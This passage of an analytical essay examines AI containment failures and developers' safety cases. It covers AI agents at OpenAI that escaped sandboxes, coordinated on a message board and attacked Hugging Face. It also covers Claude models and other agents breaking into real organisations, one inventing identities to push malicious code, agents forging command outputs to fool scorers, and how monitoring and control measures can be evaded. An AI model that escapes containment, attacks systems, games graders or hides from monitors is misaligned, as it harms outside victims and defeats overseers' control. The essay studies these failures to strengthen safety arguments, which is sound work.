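| From 12 May | Exchanged messages | No | No control prevented it | A team noticed in late May | None that stopped it |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | The risk, but not this route | Yes | The same team | None that stopped it |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took over Artifactory | Not this flaw | Yes | An alert on 27 June, then the crash | The run continued until OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5–6 July |
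| 8–9 July | Regained internet access and messaging | Both had happened before | The repairs did not cover the new routes | Not at the time | No |
| 10–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Contact with forbidden sites, but not this attack | Yes, at both companies | Hugging Face did | Hugging Face cut off access |
| 9–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network | Not these flaws | Yes | An alert on 19 July | OpenAI stopped the tests |

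### Warnings without a response

The intruder's dilemma correctly predicts that the agents would have to pass many stages and would leave traces. OpenAI had warnings in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, all before the attack on Hugging Face. But in the *s*/(*s* + *d*) formula, noticing an attempt adds to *d* only if someone then stops the agents. On 27 June staff identified the right test and the right service, then let the agents carry on. Target's security team likewise failed to stop the thieves, although it received an urgent alert before they sent out any data.

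The response on 5 July was more substantial, but it dealt with particular flaws in Artifactory and left that exit in place. OpenAI was then relying on the completeness claim that Artifactory contained no other flaw an agent could use to reach the internet. That claim proved false about a day after testing resumed. After the July attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment, which closed that exit regardless of any remaining flaws.

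In July, the agents reached the internet through an exit that OpenAI had deliberately provided. An interface argument would have included that exit, but its claim that nothing harmful could pass through it would have been false. The message board, however, was an unlisted path, because OpenAI had not expected agents in separate sandboxes to work together.

Artifactory was also a shared gateway. Such a gateway helps a defender much more if it is small enough to check and keeps its users apart. Artifactory was a large commercial program in which agents found several unknown flaws, and it let agents from different sandboxes interact.

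METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much the message board helped the attackers. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents shared tools, assigned each other work and persuaded some to risk failing their own tasks to help the group.

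Multiple containment stages give less protection when agents share progress. Suppose agents face three stages and pass each with probability 0.2. An agent that has to start again after every failure needs an average of 155 tries at individual stages to get through all three. If a stage stays open to everyone once any agent has passed it, the group needs an average of only 15, so the defender has far fewer failures to notice. If each try has a 1% chance of getting all the agents shut down, sharing progress raises their chance of eventually getting through all three stages from 39% to 86%.

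Some agents' restraint didn't make up for this, because hundreds of others carried on with the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents that refused to take part because the attack was unethical, and one that hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in quickly, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

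Earlier failures may also have made later ones more likely, because training was making the model better at escaping while the defenders repaired the sandbox. The model that did most of the damage had trained while the first message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI found that its agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the training runs went on, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it.

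### OpenAI's lessons

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident. The virtual machine and the network filter were separate layers, but on 9 July an agent broke through the virtual machine and used Artifactory to get round the filter. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. It now plans to isolate high-risk work from the network twice, at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, so that one compromised service does not defeat both barriers.

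It also warned that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". A shared login for installing software and a service that can download packages each look fairly harmless, and tokens that strangers have exposed on the internet are hardly a flaw in the sandbox. The agents used all three to reach Hugging Face. A list of individual weaknesses could have included the login and the service and still missed the path, as in the earlier example of the log folder and maintenance script. OpenAI adds that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can accidentally open a gap, so it plans to have its own models attack the research environment continuously.

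OpenAI found that safeguards it already used for customers would have caught much of the activity. One of these has a second model review risky actions before they run. OpenAI tested it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Running the agents with the instructions and software that customers get reduced their tendency to break into other systems, more than 100-fold in some experiments. OpenAI also reported that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which had not been running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

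These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, partly in preliminary experiments, and METR's agreement with the company did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. The reviewer was also absent when the agents in the records acted, so they were not trying to get past it. A hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of 700 attackers, although so few might never have built a message board. Some filters could not have stayed on because they would have blocked the hacking that the test was meant to measure.

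Monitoring also depends on an accurate record of what the agents did. METR found false command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Most were small tests of a technique that agents hoped would fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts differ from those logs.

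Someone would still have had to act on a flag from any of these safeguards. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would have had to pause the agents on 27 June while they worked out what the agents were doing. Half an hour is short compared with the 13 hours it took agents to spread through Hugging Face, but it might not be short compared with an attack by a faster group.

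### Anthropic's missing barrier

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model, and the earliest was in April.

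Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The models therefore did not need to find a flaw in a sandbox to reach real systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one by exploiting basic weaknesses.

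Any list of routes out of a sandbox would include an internet connection, which is about the most obvious one. An enumeration argument would have failed here because the barrier it described was absent. It would have assumed that the list matched the system in actual use and that each path was blocked, and both premises were false. Trying to connect to the internet from the machines before the test began would have shown this, without anyone having to imagine new attacks. Anthropic says this kind of validation, along with live monitoring, could have prevented the incidents.

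The same mistake weakened a second defence, the model's own judgement about what it should attack. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 carried on even after it recognised that its target was real, so the false instruction can't explain everything it did. The research model stopped when it realised that a target had no connection with the exercise. Anthropic thinks newer models may respond better, but cautions that three incidents are too few to show this.

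Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had carried that risk, a developer who checked 1,000 of them would have had a 4% chance of seeing any break-in. The risk may have been much higher in environments that were actually online, and four of the six runs used the same scenario. Testing the connection would have found the fault far more efficiently than waiting for a model to use it.

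Nobody noticed the incidents for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi questions Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour, given that it found these cases only after OpenAI's announcement. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, similarly argued in a follow-up letter to the company that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Once Anthropic began looking, it stopped all its cyber tests on the first day and identified all three incidents by the second.

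### The UK institute's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

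In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. A safety case that listed only ways out of the sandbox could have been correct and still covered none of the 19 actions, because the agents used a connection they were allowed to use. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. More capable models then raised the risk from this path above the threshold at which a path matters, although the test environment had not changed.

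The response was much faster than OpenAI's. On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days. The institute has since begun introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test.

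The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. As with Artifactory, separate sandboxes did not isolate the agents, because every agent could reach the same outside service.

### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

A safeguard against misuse can also be missing from part of a system. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not cover conversations on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside suppliers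 had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of the suppliers could not reliably have screened out even less capable attackers.

A single setting, intended only for internal use, had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations. The two safeguards would look like separate layers in a safety case, one to block dangerous requests and the other to alert staff to them, but they failed together, and the lack of logs made it harder to notice that the filters were off.

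Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The filters may have worked well wherever they ran, so testing them more thoroughly would not have revealed the gap. Someone would have had to list every way of reaching the models and check that the filters were active on each. Anthropic later corrected its February risk rating.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model review everything people typed during those months. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety testing, leaving 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The model flagged safety tests, so it could recognise dangerous content, but these results don't show how much it missed.

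An open path may therefore go unused for a long time, but Anthropic had less reason than usual to expect that here. It judged that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers, perhaps doing safety testing. It also concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely. That inference is right, because finding such a large gap after eleven months is evidence that the earlier search was not thorough.

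A few contractors did exploit a different flaw on the same platforms, obtaining a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

### What the disclosed failures can't tell us

These cases are a selected sample that excludes failures nobody noticed, failures companies didn't disclose, and cases where containment worked. *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more incidents on 4 August, the day AISI published its findings. That made at least four such disclosures in a month. Anthropic's earliest incident was already three months old, and came to light because OpenAI's announcement had given the company a reason to look, so the run of disclosures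 doesn't show that agents suddenly became harder to contain that summer.

Early accounts can also leave out the most useful facts. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the warnings in May and June. Other AI executives soon pressed for details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* put the delay before OpenAI recognised its models' role at a week or more. The delay was almost ten weeks when measured from the first message between agents. Without the August report, an outsider would probably have blamed a new software flaw and missed the decision to let the agents continue.

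Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face case, because the victim went to law enforcement before anyone had identified the agents. But companies choose when to investigate and how much to publish. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from METR's report.

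The tests were also unusually likely to provoke this behaviour. Agents were told to hack, with some safeguards turned off, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

One escape refutes the claim that a particular sandbox has no open path, however many other sandboxes held, so selection matters less for universal claims like this one. But it matters a great deal for estimating how often containment fails. Agents broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, and took unauthorised action in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but the two organisations counted different things, and all of AISI's agents had internet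 access.

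## What do AI developers' published cases say about coverage?

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models pose after finding that they had broken into real organisations. The estimate comes from a series of "risk reports" in which Anthropic argues, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The reports have the structure of a safety case, and they are the fullest public example of a developer listing pathways to harm and then arguing about what the list leaves out.

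### From nine pathways to eight

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. They defined sabotage as actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They analysed nine pathways and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

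Four months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February had eight pathways, and the August edition kept the same eight. In each, a model would do one of the following:

1. Hold back effort on safety research in general.
2. Undermine particular pieces of safety research.
3. Plant backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. Poison the training data of future models.
5. Copy itself out of the company and operate independently.
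6. Keep running inside the company without authorisation.
7. Undermine research at other large AI developers.
8. Undermine decisions in major governments.

Going from nine entries to eight doesn't necessarily make the list less complete, since one broad entry can cover what two narrow ones did. Only the fifth entry is an escape in the ordinary sense. In most of the others, the model misuses access someone has given it, so even a perfect sandbox around Anthropic's tests wouldn't address most of the list.

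In February, Anthropic also gave priority to sabotage pathways that could increase the chance of a global catastrophe by a very large amount, for example by half or more. A break-in at one company would normally fall far below that threshold.

The February report has about ten pages on the eight pathways, followed by about a page headed "Other pathways". Readers therefore have to rely mostly on the general argument about the model for reassurance about unlisted pathways.

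### The general argument and its limits

In February, Anthropic made four general claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It said that its training practices were relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals, and that its tests had found no evidence of such goals. It also said that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests, and that the model was too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm with the safeguards in place.

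The claims about goals form a trustworthiness argument, and the claim about planning is an inability argument backed by safeguards. Both arguments could cover pathways nobody has listed, if those pathways require dangerous goals or complex plans.

But Anthropic (2025) had already said in the pilot report that general points like these were not enough on their own, which was why it analysed the most salient pathways one by one. An unlisted pathway gets no such analysis, so the case against it is weaker by Anthropic's own standard.

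Some of the evidence for the general argument came from deliberate attempts to create misaligned models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a separate document on Opus 4.6, describes models that researchers trained to lie about certain subjects but that readily admitted it when pressed. The researchers needed heavy-handed training to give another model a consistent hidden objective, and further intensive training to stop it from confessing. Anthropic inferred that small deviations from its normal training were unlikely to produce a subtle saboteur, though it acknowledged that most of these experiments used less capable models than Opus 4.6.

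Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.5 score its training tasks from 0 to 100 for how strongly they might encourage a model to seek power. The grader failed to run on a small minority of tasks, and none of the others scored above 18. This check covers many tasks with little effort, but it will miss any encouragement of power-seeking that Opus 4.5 doesn't recognize.

Another part of the argument was that earlier models had been widely used without showing warning signs of dangerous goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's systems during a cyber test in January 2026. Anthropic did not find this out until August, so when it wrote its February report, the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed. The incident is not good evidence of a lasting dangerous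 goal, however, because the model had been wrongly told that it was in a simulation.

### The formal model of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes the argument more explicit. It focuses on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use. The quantity it tries to limit is the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. If we call this *R*, then

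*R* = *R*(listed) + *R*(unlisted) + *R*(engineered).

The listed term covers misalignment that arises unintentionally and does harm through one of the eight pathways. The unlisted term covers unintentional misalignment that does harm in any other way. The engineered term covers misalignment that a person or an AI deliberately built into a model. Every case that meets the definition of harmful misalignment falls under exactly one term.

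Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles set for the model. As thezvi points out, this definition excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Anthropic's February case covered agents that corrupted safety research by accident, because its definition of sabotage included altering the results of such research "inadvertently". The August case no longer covers them. Thezvi objects that much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was incidental, including the damage to its training process.

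Anthropic then divides the listed term according to the kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is

(chance that it exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent).

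Anthropic rates these factors in words, not numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with chance (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

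Anthropic rates the listed risk as very low. It rates the engineered risk as low, arguing that a backdoor that evades detection would be hard to build and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Thezvi replies that someone might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much more harm than they intended.

The total risk can't be smaller than any of the risks it includes. If the engineered risk is low rather than very low, the total must be at least low, however strong the argument about the eight pathways is. Verbal ratings also make it hard to judge what several small risks add up to. If "very low" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, for example, ten such risks could add up to 1%, which might deserve a different rating.

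### Is the threat modelling sufficient?

Claim 7, that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient", is the completeness claim, and it keeps the unlisted term low. Anthropic supports it in about two pages, compared with about nine for the claim on covert capabilities. Anthropic mainly argues that its staff have thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities they could think of.

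That is evidence of a search, but it doesn't show how good the search was. A stronger case would describe the search and report how many of the listed pathways a separate team found without seeing the list. If that team proposed ten pathways and eight were already on Anthropic's list, Anthropic would need to explain why the other two were missing.

Thezvi makes a different objection, that the eight pathways are not a fair sample of what could go wrong. Anthropic chose them and designed safeguards with them in mind, so its success in dealing with them is weak evidence of how it would deal with one it had not anticipated. The evidence would be better if the people who designed the safeguards had not known about some of the pathways.

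The list also affects how Anthropic looks for danger, because Anthropic defines misalignment as severe if it could contribute to one of its priority pathways. Testers who search for severe misalignment in this sense may pay less attention to behaviour that would matter only on an unlisted pathway.

Two paths from the external review of Google DeepMind's scheming case can be roughly compared with Anthropic's eight entries. In one, a model weakens monitoring for a more capable successor, which fits the entries on safety research and backdoors. In the other, a coding agent's server change disrupts payments, flights and hospitals, which fits none of the eight. That may not be a gap for Anthropic, which doesn't run such services and considers only the largest catastrophes, but its customers may use Claude to maintain them.

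The break-ins by Anthropic's own models were not obviously on the list either. They don't refute Claim 7, because none came close to a catastrophe. But a pathway can fall below the threshold because its usual consequences are small, even if its worst consequences are not. Anthropic would need to show that it considered the worst versions of what its models did in the summer, not just what happened.

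Claim 7 also supports other parts of the case. In Claim 5.3, Anthropic argues that irreversible harm would likely come from a model copying itself out or running unauthorised inside the company, and that Anthropic would probably stop both in time. According to thezvi, the argument for considering only these two routes refers back to Claim 7. If the list omits another route to irreversible harm, the case fails to address that risk, and its argument about safeguards is weaker too.

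### How many things must go right for the model?

Claim 4.5 helps support Anthropic's view that unknown, context-dependent misalignment would do little harm. The argument is a version of the intruder's dilemma, in which a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic argues that current models are not capable enough to manage them all.

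Suppose a pathway has six necessary steps, and the model has a 30% chance of completing each one after completing the earlier ones. Its chance of completing all six is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. The argument is strong for a single attempt, and the steps don't have to be independent as long as each percentage is conditional on the model completing the earlier steps.

But many copies of Anthropic's models work at once. If nobody noticed the failures, a thousand independent attempts, each with a 0.07% chance of success, would give a 52% chance of at least one success. A way to skip steps would raise that chance further.

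The long chain of steps protects the developer, but it also makes the risk grow quickly as models improve. If a new model had a 60% chance of completing each step instead of 30%, its chance of completing all six would be 64 times higher, at 4.7%. A single training run could well improve coding, planning and stealth together. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities or behaviour with scale as one limitation of its case. Claim 4.5 therefore needs fresh evidence for each new model, even if the company's safeguards stay the same.

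Anthropic can argue that copying a model out of its data centre takes many steps, but nobody can count the steps on an unlisted pathway. A general limit on the model's ability to plan might still make escape by a long unlisted pathway unlikely, but it would do little to prevent escape by a short one.

### Would Anthropic notice repeated attempts?

Claim 5.1 is that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from reversible threats inside the company, leaving aside the threat that models generally hold back effort. The argument has four steps. A model trying to do such harm would probably have to try many times. Many of those attempts would probably happen where Anthropic monitors its models. Anthropic would probably detect at least one of them. It would then probably stop the harm.

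Here Anthropic is the one that needs four things to go right in succession. If each step has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Four steps that are each "likely" to hold may therefore have not much better than even odds of all holding. For 90% confidence in the whole chain, each step would need a chance of about 97.4%.

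Repeated attempts can strengthen the detection step. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance of reaching a person who recognises it, the chance that someone has noticed is 57% after ten attempts and 98% after fifty. This reasoning applies better to a slow campaign to corrupt research than to a backdoor in code, which a model might need to plant only once.

The calculation fails if the model can tell which of its work is unmonitored. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring misses some agentic work in ways that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict. If there is a 20% chance that a harmful model would act only where it is unmonitored, the chance of detecting it cannot exceed 80%, however many attempts it makes.

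Filtering can also discard genuine alerts before anyone acts on them. According to thezvi, Anthropic's second stage of automated review cuts the number of false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two of the tests, it also discarded most of the genuine cases. Random losses like these would matter less against a model that tries many times, but a filter that reliably discarded a particular kind of sabotage would be a much bigger problem, because every attempt of that kind would get through.

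Thezvi gives another reason to doubt that one detection is enough. Anthropic already sees its models misbehave in minor ways and tolerates some of it, so staff might mistake an early sign of serious sabotage for more overeagerness, much as Target's security team may have mistaken a real alert for routine noise.

The break-ins found in the summer are an imperfect test of Claim 5.1, because they happened during cyber tests rather than ordinary internal work. Still, the first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, left out some that it should have included. Anthropic discovered the omission while collecting transcripts for METR, which led it to the January break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan that flagged 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

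Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would have had a 6% chance of finding all four. But a search that caught three quarters would have had a 32% chance, so four incidents are too few to show that the search misses very little. All four also came from tests built by the same outside company, and the searchers already knew what the incidents looked like. Other kinds of incidents might be harder to find.

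### What if the models can hide what they are doing?

Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims in its August case would fail without Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it relies on to evaluate models and limit their harm. Claim 1 has much the same role as the claim about stealth in Google DeepMind's scheming case.

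This is because much of the evidence is that nobody has seen the model behave badly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has severe misalignment, and that the tests would expose it 95% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the model could hide well enough for the tests to expose it only 20% of the time, the same result would lower the chance only to 8%. If Anthropic is 90% sure that the model can't hide this well, the chance after a clean result is about 1.4%, so a 10% doubt about Claim 1 more than doubles the remaining risk.

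The same doubt would affect several claims at once. Good behaviour in earlier models would be weaker evidence about the new one, a clean alignment test would mean less, and Anthropic would be less likely to detect repeated attempts. The model would also be better at staying hidden, which is one of the things it has to get right under Claim 4.5. These claims could therefore fail together, just as every stage of a sandbox can fail when a single password opens them all. Counting them as separate lines of defence would overstate the overall safety.

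Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models do poorly on tests of whether they can reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but notes that the evidence is circular, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose. Examining a model's internal activity gives some reassurance because it relies less on the model's cooperation.

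Anthropic also asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring. Mythos 5 and Model 2 both failed to mention some simple ways of switching the monitoring off that Anthropic already knew about. The models may have been unaware of them, or may have chosen not to mention them. Claim 1 makes the first explanation more likely.

### What outside reviewers had to work with

METR has reviewed Anthropic's argument at each main stage. Anthropic published METR's independent review of the 2025 pilot alongside an internal review. In March 2026, METR published reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

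For those reviews, Anthropic gave METR the passages it had removed from the public version and other unpublished evidence. METR (2026) also drew on outside research, its own measurement of the length of software tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, and early results from unreleased tests. These gave the reviewers evidence that didn't come from Anthropic, though METR hadn't collected all of it for the review. Such evidence helps most with claims about what a model can do and much less with the completeness claim, because reviewers can't tell from a model's score on software tasks that the list omits a ninth pathway.

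The reviewers of the August report had less to work with. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a report can check whether its conclusions follow and suggest other pathways, but they can't inspect the systems for connections the report doesn't mention.

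According to thezvi, a METR staff member searched for gaps more directly by attacking Anthropic's monitoring system, and found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This shows that Anthropic's list of weaknesses was incomplete. The result is mildly reassuring if the worst weaknesses are the easiest to find, but one person's search can't establish that they are.

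The August report also includes a review by Claude, which raised the concern that Anthropic's training might teach models to do well on the company's alignment tests without making them safer. Claude's criticism of its own developer was useful, but a Claude model is a poor choice as the only check for missing pathways. It may share the blind spots of the models under review, and one thing the report has to establish is whether it can be trusted.

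### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. In August, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

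According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its claims about the pathways probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose the higher rating of "low" because it had become less certain. That was sensible, because the incidents showed that Anthropic could be wrong about its own test environments and not notice for months, even though they revealed little about a model's chance of, say, poisoning training data.

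Thezvi would be inclined to call the risk medium. Without agreed numbers for words like "medium", it is hard to tell how far this is from Anthropic's position. It is also hard to tell what evidence would move Anthropic to "medium", or whether that rating would require it to do anything differently.

### Confidence in a cyber misuse case

Arguments about misuse also depend on many claims all being true. The 2024 template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues applies the standard inability argument to cyberattacks. A developer lists risk models (accounts of how someone could use the AI to cause serious harm) and shows that the AI fails simpler proxy tasks for each one.

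This requires more than one completeness claim. The risk models must cover the kinds of attack that matter, and the proxy tasks must cover the ways an AI could help with each one. An AI that fails at writing new exploits, for example, might still help an attacker by sorting through stolen passwords. The testers must also get the AI to do its best, or its failures will be weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve with it.

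Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of an argument like this. If the components are independent, each must hold with 99.3% confidence (0.95^(1/7)) for the whole to reach 95%. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be about 70% (0.95⁷).

The strict requirement can hold even if the doubts aren't independent. If they never overlap, they add up, and seven doubts of 0.71% make 5%, so each component again needs about 99.3%. If they always occur together, 95% for each is enough, but a developer can't assume that they do without knowing why the components would fail.

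Parallel arguments relax the requirement, because the conclusion is secure if any one of them is sound. Suppose a developer has two independent arguments for the same claim. To be 95% confident that at least one is sound, it can accept a 22.4% doubt about each, since 0.224 × 0.224 is about 0.05. If each argument has seven components, the requirements are:

| Independent arguments | Confidence needed in each argument | Confidence needed in each component |
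|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 93.6% |

A second argument lets the developer tolerate about five times as much doubt about each component. In a cyber misuse case, one argument might be that the AI can't give dangerous help, and another that filters would block such help if it could. A developer could more plausibly be 96% than 99% confident in a judgement about what attackers will do, though 96% is still demanding.

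The benefit shrinks if the arguments share a component. Suppose both rely on the same list of risk models, and the developer has 96.4% confidence in each component, as in the table. Confidence that at least one argument is sound then falls from 95% to about 93%. If the developer were only 90% confident in the list, that confidence could not exceed 90%, however many arguments it built on the list.
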